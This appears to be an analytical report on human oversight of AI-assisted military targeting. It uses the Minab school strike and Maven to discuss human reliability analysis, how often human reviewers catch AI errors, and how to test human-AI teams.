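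The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams mapped where civilians were and suggested less dangerous ways to strike, among other checks. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work under the Biden administration. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Over twelve hours, one person checking 1,000 targets would have 43 seconds for each, while ten people splitting the work would have about seven minutes.

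### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon investigated but had not released its report by mid-October. Most of what is public about the investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials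 used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018, which show a soccer pitch and playground markings.

Someone entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract. If the officials are right, part of the problem was that staff misunderstood what Maven does,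 which training or a plain warning on the screen might have corrected.

Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. This is compatible with the officials' account, since relying too much on software is a human error. But NDTV's headline goes further than the evidence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that public reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

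How much the lack of time mattered is also uncertain. Officials said that the order for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalize targets, and that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They listed this urgency as one condition for the error, along with the old intelligence, the staff cuts and the reliance on AI. But nobody has said publicly how long anyone looked at the Minab site. Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the classification unless they compared old and new satellite pictures, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. More time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to get a newer picture or find the analyst's note.

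No one from the civilian harm team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials attributed the omission to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. It is unknown whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about the site.

The Pentagon has said little in reply. A spokesperson declined to comment because of the investigation, and a senior administration official said the United States does not target civilians. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised Congress transparency. In October, a Pentagon official said there were "no updates to announce", and unnamed sources said senior officials wanted to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. United Nations investigators concluded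 in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which some staff had apparently believed it already did. It still can't correct the database itself.

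### The September hearing

Witnesses at a September 16 hearing on military AI, held by the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, warned that AI-assisted targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets, and that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics center, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir.

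Cooper gave the Pentagon's general position in March, saying that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He also said AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. He and the witnesses could both be right. If 20 reviewers divided 5,000 targets a day among themselves and spent 20 seconds on each, a human would have approved every target, and each reviewer would have been busy for only 6 percent of the day. To settle the disagreement, the Pentagon would have to release the actual review times and show how often reviewers caught wrong targets.

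### Whether AI frees attention

Supporters of Maven argue that it gives people more time to think. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March that before such software, staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. He was speaking from memory, and CSIS cites no measurement to support the figures.

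Taking those figures at face value, suppose a target used to require an hour of work, including just under two minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting and the same staff handled ten times as many targets, they could spend six minutes analyzing each one, more than three times as long as before. With fifty times as many targets, they would have only 72 seconds for each, which is less than before. CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and quotes an official in Manson's book who credits language models with another fivefold increase in speed. Whether the software gives staff more time to analyze each target therefore depends on how many more targets commanders ask for.

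Staff can also spend more time on some targets than on others. If 900 of the first day's 1,000 targets were radars and missile sites that needed only ten minutes each, 20 reviewers would have more than three hours for each of the other 100. This is probably the best use of the time software saves. But someone has to sort the targets first, and a school that the database lists as a Revolutionary Guard facility could easily end up among the targets that get ten minutes.

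There is little measured data on workload, and it comes from systems other than Maven. The 2014 meta-analysis of such systems found that more automation may reduce workload, but the effect was uncertain. The public figures for Maven cover targets, staff and time saved. A fair test would give crews the same targets with and without the software and have them rate their workload as targets arrive at several different rates. The Air Force's DASH experiments made a somewhat similar comparison of battle-management decisions with and without software.

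CSET proposes similar software for resupplying artillery units with ammunition and for planning daily air sorties, which now follows a 72-hour cycle. It expects the software to make both jobs faster with fewer people, while keeping quality and human judgment. The staff savings are again a forecast, because these case studies describe possible uses. CSET finds the main obstacle is access to data, much of which is kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. A change in one of those files might not reach a planning tool, much as the analyst's note on Minab did not reach the targeting database.

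### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which would take over more of the searching. Its software agents are programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. They will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The key contractors are Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, and the program's partners are the commands for the Pacific, Europe and South America. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, that commanders remain in charge of every decision, and that the system will undergo rigorous testing.

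The announcement gives a speed for producing options but none for reviewing them. Suppose the agents present a new option every five minutes on average and a commander needs four minutes to examine one. The commander is then busy 80 percent of the time, and by the formula for random arrivals, an option waits 16 minutes on average before the commander starts on it. By then a mobile launcher may have driven away. The commander can examine each option for less time, hand some to the staff or have the software show fewer. If the software shows fewer, somebody should occasionally take the time to check what it left out.

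Supervising the agents is a separate job. An agent may consult new sources or pass work to other agents, so the person in charge may not know what an option is based on. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such systems weaken the operator's mental model, leave less time to intervene and add to the load of supervision. In terms of fan-out, interactions get longer and neglect time becomes harder to judge. A defense intelligence security official outside the program told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, but was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents.

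The Pentagon set a July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network. Kane and Chaudhry write that it missed the deadline and, as of mid-August, had said nothing about the projects' status, so there is still time to write a limit on the reviewers' utilization into the requirements. The software could hold back less urgent options whenever a commander's staff were busy more than 70 percent of the time, though its ranking of urgency would then need testing too.

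## Why there is so little data on human failure rates with AI

An IMPRINT simulation needs a human error rate for each task, and nobody has a good one for checking a trained model's output. If an analyst assumes soldiers catch 90 percent of wrong boxes but they actually catch 40 percent, the crew will let through six times as many as planned.

The missing figure is a human error probability, the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Nuclear engineers have used human reliability analysis to estimate these probabilities for decades, and the Department of Defense also recommends the method to its programs.

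### How human reliability analysis works

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) reports that Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented an early version in 1962. In the method's final form, analysts take error probabilities from the tables in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

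*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) works through an emergency in which a reactor slowly loses cooling water. The analyst visits the plant, walks through the emergency procedure with the operators and breaks it into steps. In one step, an operator has to monitor the pressure and temperature of the cooling water and compare them with a curve on a graph. The operator could skip the step, or misread the pressure, the temperature or the curve.

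For each error, the analyst looks up a nominal probability, which applies to staff with at least six months in the job, working in normal conditions. Misreading a chart recorder, for example, has a nominal probability of 0.006. The analyst then adjusts the probability for the circumstances. Moderately high stress doubles it for simple steps and multiplies it by five for tasks such as monitoring. The analyst also raises it for newcomers. For diagnosis, where time matters most, the analyst uses a separate model to estimate the chance that a crew has still not recognized the problem a given number of minutes after the first clear signal.

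The last adjustment is for dependence, the effect of one failure on the chance of another. A second operator in the control room might notice the first one's mistake, but in this emergency he spends most of his time on the telephone, directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain judge that he would catch about half the errors. THERP calls this "high dependence" and gives it a formula:

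chance that the second operator also fails = (1 + k) / 2

Here k is the chance that the second operator would fail if the first had no influence on him. For the monitoring step, this gives:

| Possible error | Nominal probability | Stress multiplier | First operator errs | Second also fails | Error remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the step | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| Misreads pressure on a chart recorder | 0.006 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.515 | 0.015 |
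| Misreads temperature on a digital display | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.003 |
| Misreads the curve | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.026 |

The chance that at least one of these errors remains is 5.3 percent. If the second operator checked everything independently, it would be 0.4 percent, so the judgment about dependence changes the estimate about fourteenfold.

Bell and Swain calculate an 8.2 percent chance of failure across all the critical steps in the control room. This falls to 7.3 percent when they add an alarm that could remind an operator of a forgotten step. The chart recorder and the graph contribute most of the risk in the monitoring step. Replacing the recorder with a digital display would lower that step's total from 5.3 to about 4.1 percent, and a program manager could weigh that improvement against the price of the display.

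### Where the numbers came from

During the 1960s, Swain and his colleagues at Sandia compiled a bank of human error rates, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. They later applied the method to power plants, where there was little error data. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the handbook's probabilities are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the uncertainty ranges around them are based on judgment.

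Expert estimates filled many of the remaining gaps. A study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested ways of asking experts for error probabilities and found their answers consistent. But it could not check those answers against actual error rates, because none were available.

The dependence formulas have a still weaker basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write that Swain's handbook gave no documented reason for the formulas' values and recommended revising them as data appeared. Analysts still use them unchanged after more than forty years. Yang and Park estimated dependence from an experiment in which students operated a simplified reactor simulator. On their scale, 0 percent means failing one step has no effect on a later one, and 100 percent means the later step always fails too. THERP's "high dependence"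 is 50 percent. Their estimates for eight pairs of steps ranged from 20 to 100 percent.

Those estimates are preliminary and the samples are tiny. For one pair of steps, 12 students attempted both. Three failed the first, and one of those three also failed the second, which gives an estimate of 33 percent. Yang and Park used students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on the simulator.

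### Why the old numbers do not fit

An analyst could still use the THERP tables to estimate some of a soldier's errors with the targeting aid, such as pressing the wrong button among several that look alike. The tables are much less help with the soldier's main task. Bell and Swain note that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making. A pressure gauge in a power plant is also nearly always right, so the analyst mostly has to estimate how often people misread it. The targeting aid's label can be wrong, so a soldier can read "tank" correctly and still make a mistake by believing it.

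Using the old figures anyway could lead to a large error. According to Boring, nominal error probabilities for skilled actions range from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An analyst who entered 1 in 100 for confirming a wrong box would assume that soldiers catch 99 percent of the software's mistakes. In Tatasciore's experiment with uncrewed vehicles, students caught about 72 percent. Although their task was different from the soldier's, the gap is too large to ignore.

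*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) explains why human reliability analysis methods are hard to adapt to AI. Each method has a fixed set of task types and context factors, none of them designed for AI. An analyst can count the AI as part of the display, as added complexity or as a training problem, but the multipliers for those factors were not set with AI in mind. If the AI system keeps learning, the analysis also goes out of date.

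Over-reliance is even harder to represent. A conventional analysis produces one probability for a task, but people may come to depend on a machine gradually, over months in which it works well. Skogstad and colleagues worry that operators who are officially in charge could slowly stop taking part in the decision without anyone intending it. Analysts would probably overestimate the reliability of an operator who almost never acts but must take over at the right moment.

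### The team error formula

For a person who checks an AI's output, a single error probability is not enough. The person can accept a wrong output or override a right one, and the two mistakes have different causes. The team's error rate combines them:

team error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

In this formula, e is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the person catches, and w is the share of correct outputs that the person overrides.

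Suppose the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time and the person wrongly overrides 2 percent of its correct outputs. If the person catches 90 percent of the AI's errors, the team's error rate is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.024, or 2.4 percent. If the person catches only 40 percent, the rate is 4.9 percent, barely better than the AI alone. Below 38 percent, the team does worse than the AI alone.

A better AI raises the break-even point. If the AI errs only 1 percent of the time and wrongful overrides stay at 2 percent, the team will err about 2 percent of the time even if the operator catches every AI error. That is twice the error rate of the AI alone. By this measure, the operator adds more errors than they remove and should have a smaller role.

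But the formula weights both kinds of mistake equally, and a commander might consider a strike on a friendly truck ten times as bad as a missed chance to hit a tank. With that weighting, a person who catches 90 percent of the errors cuts the total harm by about 86 percent, even after counting the harm from wrongful overrides. A program therefore has to measure c and w separately and decide how heavily to weight each kind of mistake.

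The formula also covers only cases where the AI produces an output, but the targeting aid can fail by drawing no box around an enemy vehicle. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same problem in nuclear safety reviews, where a reviewer may take a lack of output from the AI as evidence that nothing is wrong.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) is more hopeful about combining two imperfect searchers. If a person misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI misses 40 percent, the paper multiplies the two rates to get a joint miss rate of 8 percent. This works if their errors are nearly unrelated, as the paper assumes, and it is a good reason to have both search the same picture separately. The calculation fails if the person searches only where the AI has flagged something. If the absence of a flag led the person to miss 60 percent of the hazards that the AI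 missed, the two together would miss 24 percent, more than the person would miss alone.

### What it costs to measure a catch rate

Testers can measure wrongful overrides fairly cheaply because most of an AI's outputs are correct. In 1,000 trials with an AI that errs 5 percent of the time, about 950 outputs are right, and an override rate of 2 percent will be accurate to within about one percentage point. The same 1,000 trials contain only about 50 AI errors. If people catch 90 percent of them, the margin is about eight points either way:

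margin = 1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) / number of AI errors) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.083

The factor 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent confidence. To narrow the margin to two percentage points, testers would need about 860 AI errors, which would take about 17,300 trials. At ten seconds a box, that is 48 hours of reviewing. If the AI erred only 1 percent of the time, it would be 240 hours, so the person's performance takes longer to measure as the software improves. More trials are needed if a few soldiers do all the reviewing.

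Testers can save time by planting extra errors. If a quarter of the boxes are wrong, 1,000 trials contain 250 errors instead of 50. But people look harder when a machine often fails, so this test will probably overstate how many errors they catch in normal service. A careful program could run a large test with planted errors and a smaller one at the software's real error rate, then compare the results.

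A small test is often enough for a crude decision. A test with fifty errors can distinguish a person who catches 90 percent of them from one who catches 40 percent, and so show whether the person is helping at all.

Showing that failures are very rare takes many trials. If a crew makes no mistakes in 300 trials, its true failure rate is probably below 1 percent, because a crew that failed 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of making none. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 such trials.

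An NRC study of examinations for nuclear operators covered 4,071 critical tasks in simulators, of which operators failed 45, or 1.1 percent. At that rate, an examiner who watched 300 tasks would see about three failures, too few to tell which tasks or conditions were difficult. The study also warned against drawing direct conclusions about how operators would perform in a real accident.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) puts the required failure rate for nuclear process control at around one in a million. Demonstrating that rate by observing people would take three million trials without a failure, which nobody could run. This is one reason analysts break work into steps and multiply probabilities. They can combine a person who fails one time in a hundred with alarms, backup equipment and automatic shutdown, provided that the same cause doesn't disable several of them at once.

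### What keeps the data scarce

Testing takes people and time, which explains part of the shortage of data. For a simple targeting aid, a lack of people can't be the whole reason, because ten soldiers could complete 48 hours of reviewing in a day. A lack of people matters more for a Patriot battery, where one trial might take a full crew half an hour in a simulator, so 17,300 trials would take more than 8,600 hours. Civil researchers have the same difficulty. Idaho National Laboratory uses students partly because licensed reactor operators are much harder to get, according to *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024).

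Responsibility is probably the larger problem. Under Instruction 5000.95, a program manager must ensure that engineers use human performance data, but none of the manager's three duties covers pooling those data across programs. A manager who paid for 17,300 trials would bear the whole cost, while later programs would get much of the benefit. The gap predates machine learning, as GAO's 1981 complaint about the services' failure reports shows.

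The nuclear industry's regulator, the NRC, needs human error probabilities for its own decisions, so its staff have gathered figures from plant operations, simulators, experiments and other industries into 27 tables. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, the draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra which presents the tables, explains that many older methods of estimating these probabilities lacked a strong basis in data. The resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. No comparable public collection seems to exist for AI-enabled military systems.

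Combat could supply many more cases than any test, but only if somebody finds out afterwards whether the AI was right. The strike on the Minab school came to light because so many people died. A strike on an empty warehouse that the software had labeled a missile store might never attract attention. If a reviewer rejects a box that the software correctly drew around a launcher, the launcher may drive away and nobody will learn of the mistake. Combat records are therefore likely to undercount both kinds of mistake, and by unknown amounts.

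New software versions shorten the time available to collect data. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* that updates are meant to make an AI system better than it was when new, while changes in its surroundings can make it "age" much faster than ordinary equipment. The rate at which operators catch errors in one version may therefore be wrong for the next.

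How much this matters depends on how often people use the system. A unit that reviews 1,000 boxes a day would encounter about 700 AI errors in the two weeks between versions. If someone later determined whether each box was correct, the unit could measure the catch rate to within about two percentage points. The Patriot batteries in Iraq engaged only nine ballistic missiles, which is too few to learn much about a crew's error rate, even if the software never changed.

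Some systems may not record what their users decide. A log of those decisions would need at least the model version, the model's output, the user's response and the response time. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept advice, which would require such a log. Central Command has not published how often reviewers rejected targets in Maven, and it is unclear from public accounts whether anyone counts the rejections.

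Secrecy is an obvious reason for the lack of published data, but it does less to explain why data might not be collected, and some findings are published anyway. DOT&E published the IVAS headset's poor test results, and researchers surveyed serving Israeli military personnel about advice from a targeting aid. A military could publish how often its crews catch an AI's errors without revealing any targets, although it might not want an enemy to know how easily those crews are fooled.

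There is less evidence on whether vendors hold back data about how people use their products. Mishra and colleagues illustrate their method with status data from platforms such as OpenAI's, which can show when a service was working but not whether its users accepted a wrong answer. Defense contracts could have a similar gap if the contractor holds the usage logs and the government holds the evidence of what was actually at the target. An analyst would need both to calculate how often users catch the system's errors. A contract could close this gap by giving the government the logs, which costs little if the manager asks for them before signing.

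### Civil data that might help

The best civil records come from nuclear control rooms. Park and colleagues describe a Korean project, HuREX, that collected 165 training records from simulators of fully digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019. Licensed operators dealt with 20 scenarios, such as leaks of cooling water and a total loss of power. Analysts divided their actions into 22 types, from reading a value to diagnosing a fault, and looked for omissions and wrong actions in each. Counting both the errors and the opportunities for error produces real human error probabilities.

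A second project, at Idaho National Laboratory, used 36 professional operators and 36 students on simplified simulators. The NRC asked the laboratory to use both sets of data to study how self-checking, checking by colleagues, and automation affect error. The data on checking by colleagues are probably the nearest civil equivalent of a soldier checking a targeting aid, since they include how often a second person corrected a mistake. But the colleague was checking a human, whose mistakes may be easier to anticipate than a model's. The automation in these experiments was also conventional, such as automatic control of a reactor's rods.

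Research on autonomous ships has concentrated on finding possible errors by the operators ashore, who are supposed to supervise the ships and take control when something goes wrong. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers 100 studies, describes how researchers identify "unsafe control actions", such as a command that doesn't fit the state of the ship or the rules it must follow. They usually combine a systematic analysis of the ship's controls with a model of how the operator thinks. Designers can learn from this which mistakes to guard against, but not how often operators make them.

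Larwood and colleagues connect an AI's failures to an operator's tasks more directly. In their method, an analyst draws the decisions of the person and the machine as two parallel loops and marks every point where one passes information to the other. At each point, the analyst asks how the machine's output could fail (for instance, by being inaccurate, unstable or too confident) and how the person might misuse or ignore it. The analyst then traces each problem back to its cause and forward to its effect.

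The example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. The idea came from a 2023 incident in which a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. If the AI's recommendation takes too long to understand, the controller may stop reading its recommendations or follow them without understanding them. The underlying cause may be unfamiliar data, or software that changes its answer after a small change in the input. Engineers can do this analysis before they have built anything, and it would give a tester a good list of errors to plant, but it contains no probabilities.

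Others have suggested extending the nuclear methods. *Human Reliability Analysis*, an online summary of how three methods might handle AI advice, notes that analysts could add multipliers for the AI's reliability and the operator's trust to SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP. But they would need to rebuild SPAR-H's treatment of dependence, because the chance of an error would depend on the previous action, the AI's recommendation and the operator's response to it. The summary finds that a newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, would be easier to adapt because it already covers teamwork. Someone would still have to measure the inputs to either method.

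The military figures closest to a human error probability come from the aircraft survey of West Point cadets, who followed the AI's advice in about 8 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Published results from the Air Force's DASH experiments also include human baselines. An analyst could start from these figures but should give them a wide margin of error, since the cadets were answering a survey in which the AI's advice was scripted.

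### Whether a single rate means anything

Some researchers doubt that better data would solve the problem. A soldier might catch 90 percent of wrong boxes on a quiet morning, 60 percent after a night without sleep and 30 percent when the unit moves into snow. A single average would hide these differences, and a program could raise it by testing on more quiet mornings. Skogstad and colleagues suggest that AI may be a good occasion to replace fixed probabilities with simulations in which the operator's situation changes as events unfold.

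Bye is less worried about the existing methods. He argues that methods based on the person's role toward the technology can still be used with AI, because that role is what matters. He doubts that AI causes kinds of human failure that ordinary automation does not. His doubt is convincing about the kinds of error, since people over-trusted machines long before machine learning. But it is less convincing about error rates, because the share of a model's mistakes that a soldier catches depends on what those mistakes are, and they can change with the next update.

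Human reliability analysis never depended on the universal figure for "human error with AI" that the objection rules out. THERP starts with a nominal value and adjusts it for context. The adjustments also keep testing manageable. Suppose the catch rate depends on five factors, such as fatigue, workload, weather, training and time, each with three levels. Testing all 243 combinations with 1,000 trials each would take 243,000 trials. With multipliers, an analyst needs only one nominal rate and two multipliers for each factor, or eleven numbers.

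This shortcut is accurate only if the factors don't make each other worse. A tired soldier in snow may miss far more than the two separate multipliers predict. Xing and colleagues devote one of their 27 tables to such combined effects. Testers can check the most dangerous combinations directly and use multipliers for the rest.

Many decisions also need less precision than the objection implies. If an AI errs 5 percent of the time and soldiers wrongly override 2 percent of its correct outputs, the program manager mainly has to know whether soldiers catch more than 38 percent of the errors, the point at which their overrides fix more errors than they introduce. An estimated catch rate of 60 to 90 percent is precise enough to answer that question. If the estimate is 20 to 60 percent, the manager needs to test further before counting on the soldier as a safeguard.

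Keeping the figure up to date after each new version is harder. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, giving operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to stay involved. This would also produce a running catch rate, because the software would record which advice was bad. It would be harmless in an exercise, but in a live targeting cell the software would have to withdraw every planted error before anyone could fire because of it.

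## How programs test whether people can use a system

An exercise with planted errors would show how many wrong boxes soldiers catch. The program also has to decide which soldiers take part, what else to record and which results would delay fielding. Pentagon offices have published much advice on these choices, but little of it binds program managers.

In 2022 the National Academies published in book form a review of human-AI teaming that the Air Force Research Laboratory had requested and that the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society cites to Congress. Much of it is a research agenda, and one chapter covers how to measure the performance of human-AI teams. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed HSI among the shortcomings in the Air Force's testing of AI, along with simulated environments and a trained workforce. In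 slides from the same year, DOT&E identified the risk that the services would field AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests.

### The HSI test framework

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) published four frameworks for testing AI. They cover the model by itself, human systems integration (HSI), the model's integration with other systems, and operational testing. The April 2024 HSI framework is for people drafting a test strategy, the document that sets out what a program will test, when, and with what resources. In it, the office concedes that HSI is often an afterthought in these strategies.

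Adding user testing late is a problem because testers can't recover data that nobody collected. Suppose the strategy for the targeting aid covers only how accurately the software classifies vehicles. The developers then have no reason to log when each box appeared and when the soldier answered. If someone adds a test with soldiers a month before the event, the testers can still hand out a questionnaire, but they won't know how long each rejection took.

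The framework divides HSI into 13 concepts and groups them by the decision steps in Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop": observe and orient, decide, and act. On the targeting aid, observing and orienting would include seeing the box and understanding its confidence score. Deciding means choosing to confirm or reject the box, and acting means carrying out that choice in time, which is hard when the button is in a submenu. The grouping helps testers find the cause of a failure. One crew might let 40 wrong boxes through because it never noticed anything odd about them, and another because it ran out of time to reject them. Both crews would get the same mission score, but making the button easier to reach would help only the second.

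For evidence, the framework combines what people do, what they answer in surveys and what they explain in interviews, and ties all of it to the same mission outcome. Surveys are the cheapest part and the easiest to misread. A common one, the System Usability Scale, has ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favorable, such as "the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavorable:

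score = 2.5 × [(sum of odd answers − 5) + (25 − sum of even answers)]

A soldier who answers 4 to every favorable statement and 2 to every unfavorable one gives the aid a score of 75 out of 100, somewhat above the usual average of about 68. An aid that makes it very easy to confirm every box might also score 75, so testers have to compare the score with the number of wrong boxes the same soldier confirmed. If soldiers like the display but miss half the errors, the interviews may show why.

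The framework also warns against "golden crews", hand-picked people with more skill or practice than the units that will receive the system. Golden crews are tempting because a program office wants its system to do well and a commander wants to send good people. Suppose a golden crew catches 90 of 100 wrong boxes and an ordinary crew catches 60. Testers who relied on the golden crew's results would expect 10 errors to get through, when an ordinary unit would let through 40. A golden crew is still useful early on, because a display that even experts can't use needs a redesign. But its results can't show how the system will perform in service, just as the West Point cadets in the aircraft survey couldn't represent the general public.

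The framework's status in late 2026 is unclear. It was always advisory, so programs could ignore it without breaking a rule. Two later documents address some of the same topics. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testing, lists HSI, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas that programs need to test to avoid costly rework. It says the results should shape the unit's plan for using the system as well as the software. If the targeting aid fails in haze, for example, ordering units to switch it off in haze may be quicker than retraining the model. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, has more force because it assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

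### Trust and reliance, from definition to measurement

Of the framework's 13 concepts, trust and reliance best shows how much the design of the test matters. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help when it might not, while reliance is the behavior of using it. A soldier may distrust the targeting aid but use it anyway because there is no time to search the video, or trust it but leave it off because it drains the battery. Testers can therefore use a survey to measure trust, but they need a record of what soldiers do to measure reliance.

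The goal is calibrated reliance, so the test needs conditions in which the aid works well and others in which it works badly. Suppose the aid correctly identifies 95 percent of vehicles in daylight and 60 percent in haze, while soldiers working alone correctly identify 85 and 80 percent. They should use the aid in daylight and switch it off in haze. The testers show two crews 100 pictures in each condition and let them press a key to hide the aid's answer. For simplicity, assume that a crew using the aid always accepts its answer.

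| Crew and instructions | Uses aid in daylight | Uses aid in haze | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A, free to choose | 90% | 80% | 158 |
| Crew B, free to choose | 90% | 20% | 170 |
| Either crew, ordered to use the aid | 100% | 100% | 155 |

The difference between daylight and haze measures how well a crew adapts its reliance. It is 10 percentage points for Crew A and 70 for Crew B. Perfect choices would have produced 175 correct answers.

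The bottom row shows why a test that requires crews to use the system can't measure reliance. Both crews use it all the time and get the same score, so the testers wouldn't learn that Crew A can't tell when to switch the aid off. They might also report that crews "used the system throughout", which a reader could mistake for a sign of trust. Compulsory use is common in tests because a program that has paid for the event understandably wants data on its product.

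A compulsory test can still show which individual boxes soldiers accept and reject, as the experiments on automation bias did. It can't show whether a unit will turn the aid on, which was the main worry with the IVAS headset. If soldiers leave the aid off in haze during a voluntary test, the testers collect little data on how well they would have done with it there. A program therefore probably needs compulsory use in some sessions to measure performance and free choice in others to measure reliance.

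The test should also let soldiers decide whether to use the aid as they would in combat. They may use it because their commander is watching or the program's engineers are present. They may also avoid it if the test gives them all day for a job that takes ten minutes in combat. Testers can reduce these problems by setting a realistic time limit, scoring crews only on the mission and telling them that no one will mark them down for switching the aid off.

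Surveys and interviews then help explain the behavior. Crew A and Crew B might both rate their trust in the aid at 6 out of 7, so the survey would not distinguish them. In the interviews, Crew A might explain that they expected the aid to show low confidence scores in haze and saw none. That points to a wrong mental model, which the program can correct with training or an on-screen warning. If Crew A had said that their eyes were tired and the aid was quicker, a warning would help little.

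### Human readiness levels

Senior officials who decide whether a program goes ahead rarely read results at this level of detail. They usually get a summary, and for technology they have long had a simple scale called technology readiness levels. NASA devised it in the 1970s, and it was formalized in 1989. It now runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for a system proven in use. Until recently the Pentagon had no equivalent scale for whether people can use a system. Chris DeLuca, its director of specialty engineering, called this "a critical gap".

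Human readiness levels rate how ready a system is for people to use. The standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021, defines nine levels and pairs each with the technology readiness level of the same number.

| Level | Human readiness | Technology readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have reported basic principles of human behavior and performance | Researchers have reported basic scientific principles |
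| 2 | Designers have defined human-centered concepts and guidelines | Designers have formulated a concept |
| 3 | The program has set requirements for human performance and interaction | Experiments support the concept |
| 4 | Specialists have completed models, trade studies and tests of parts of the task | Components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Evaluators have tried prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission | Components work in a relevant environment |
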